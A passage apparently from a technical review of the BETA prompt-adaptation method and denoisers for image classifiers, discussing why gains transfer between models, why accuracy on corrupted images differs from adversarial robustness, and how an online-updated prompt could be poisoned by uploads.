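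The rest is conjecture, since none of these studies tests it. A denoiser trained on natural photographs can mostly change its output only in ways that keep it looking like a photograph, and classifiers may agree much better about those changes than about arbitrary pixel changes. BETA's border can take any pattern, so it may expose all the ways the models differ. The losses differ too, since a denoiser learns to preserve a particular label, while an entropy loss can push two models towards different labels. Much of a denoiser's benefit also comes from removing noise, which helps any classifier and needs no surrogate.

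Zhang, Niu and colleagues suggest that BETA works because a prompt that helps one network moves the image closer to the kind of image on which both networks trained, but they did not test this. If this were generally true, it would be hard to explain why the text-recognition preprocessors transferred so poorly. The results may differ because the ImageNet classifiers had learned from the same photographs, while Tesseract and EasyOCR are separate products with different training.

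### Why accuracy on damaged images is not robustness to attack

Higher accuracy on randomly corrupted images does not imply robustness to an adversary. ImageNet-C measures average accuracy on corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, while an attacker searches for the few changes most likely to fool it. In the denoising experiments by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-50 without a denoiser still had 55.8% accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a 224 by 224 image, such noise has an ℓ2 length of about 39. The perturbations in Djilani and colleagues' transfer attacks had an ℓ2 length of at most about 6, yet they fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% of images.

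Zhang, Niu and colleagues did not test BETA against any adversarial attack. They list targeted attacks among the cases where they expect BETA to fail. If the service classifies a tampered image of a pistol as a hair dryer with high confidence, the disagreement term pulls the prompt towards "hair dryer" as well.

A fixed prompt also does little to make attacks harder. Adding the same border to every image does not shrink or blur the attacker's alteration, and an attacker who knows the border can include it when calculating the attack.

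BETA keeps updating its prompt using every upload that passes the filter, so a seller might be able to submit a series of pictures that gradually makes the service misclassify everyone's pictures. The regularization would limit this, but nobody has tested by how much. Smoothing certificates from one batch also can't be reused for the next, because the prompt changes. A site that wanted both a learned prompt and certificates could learn the prompt, freeze it, and then count votes for the frozen pipeline.
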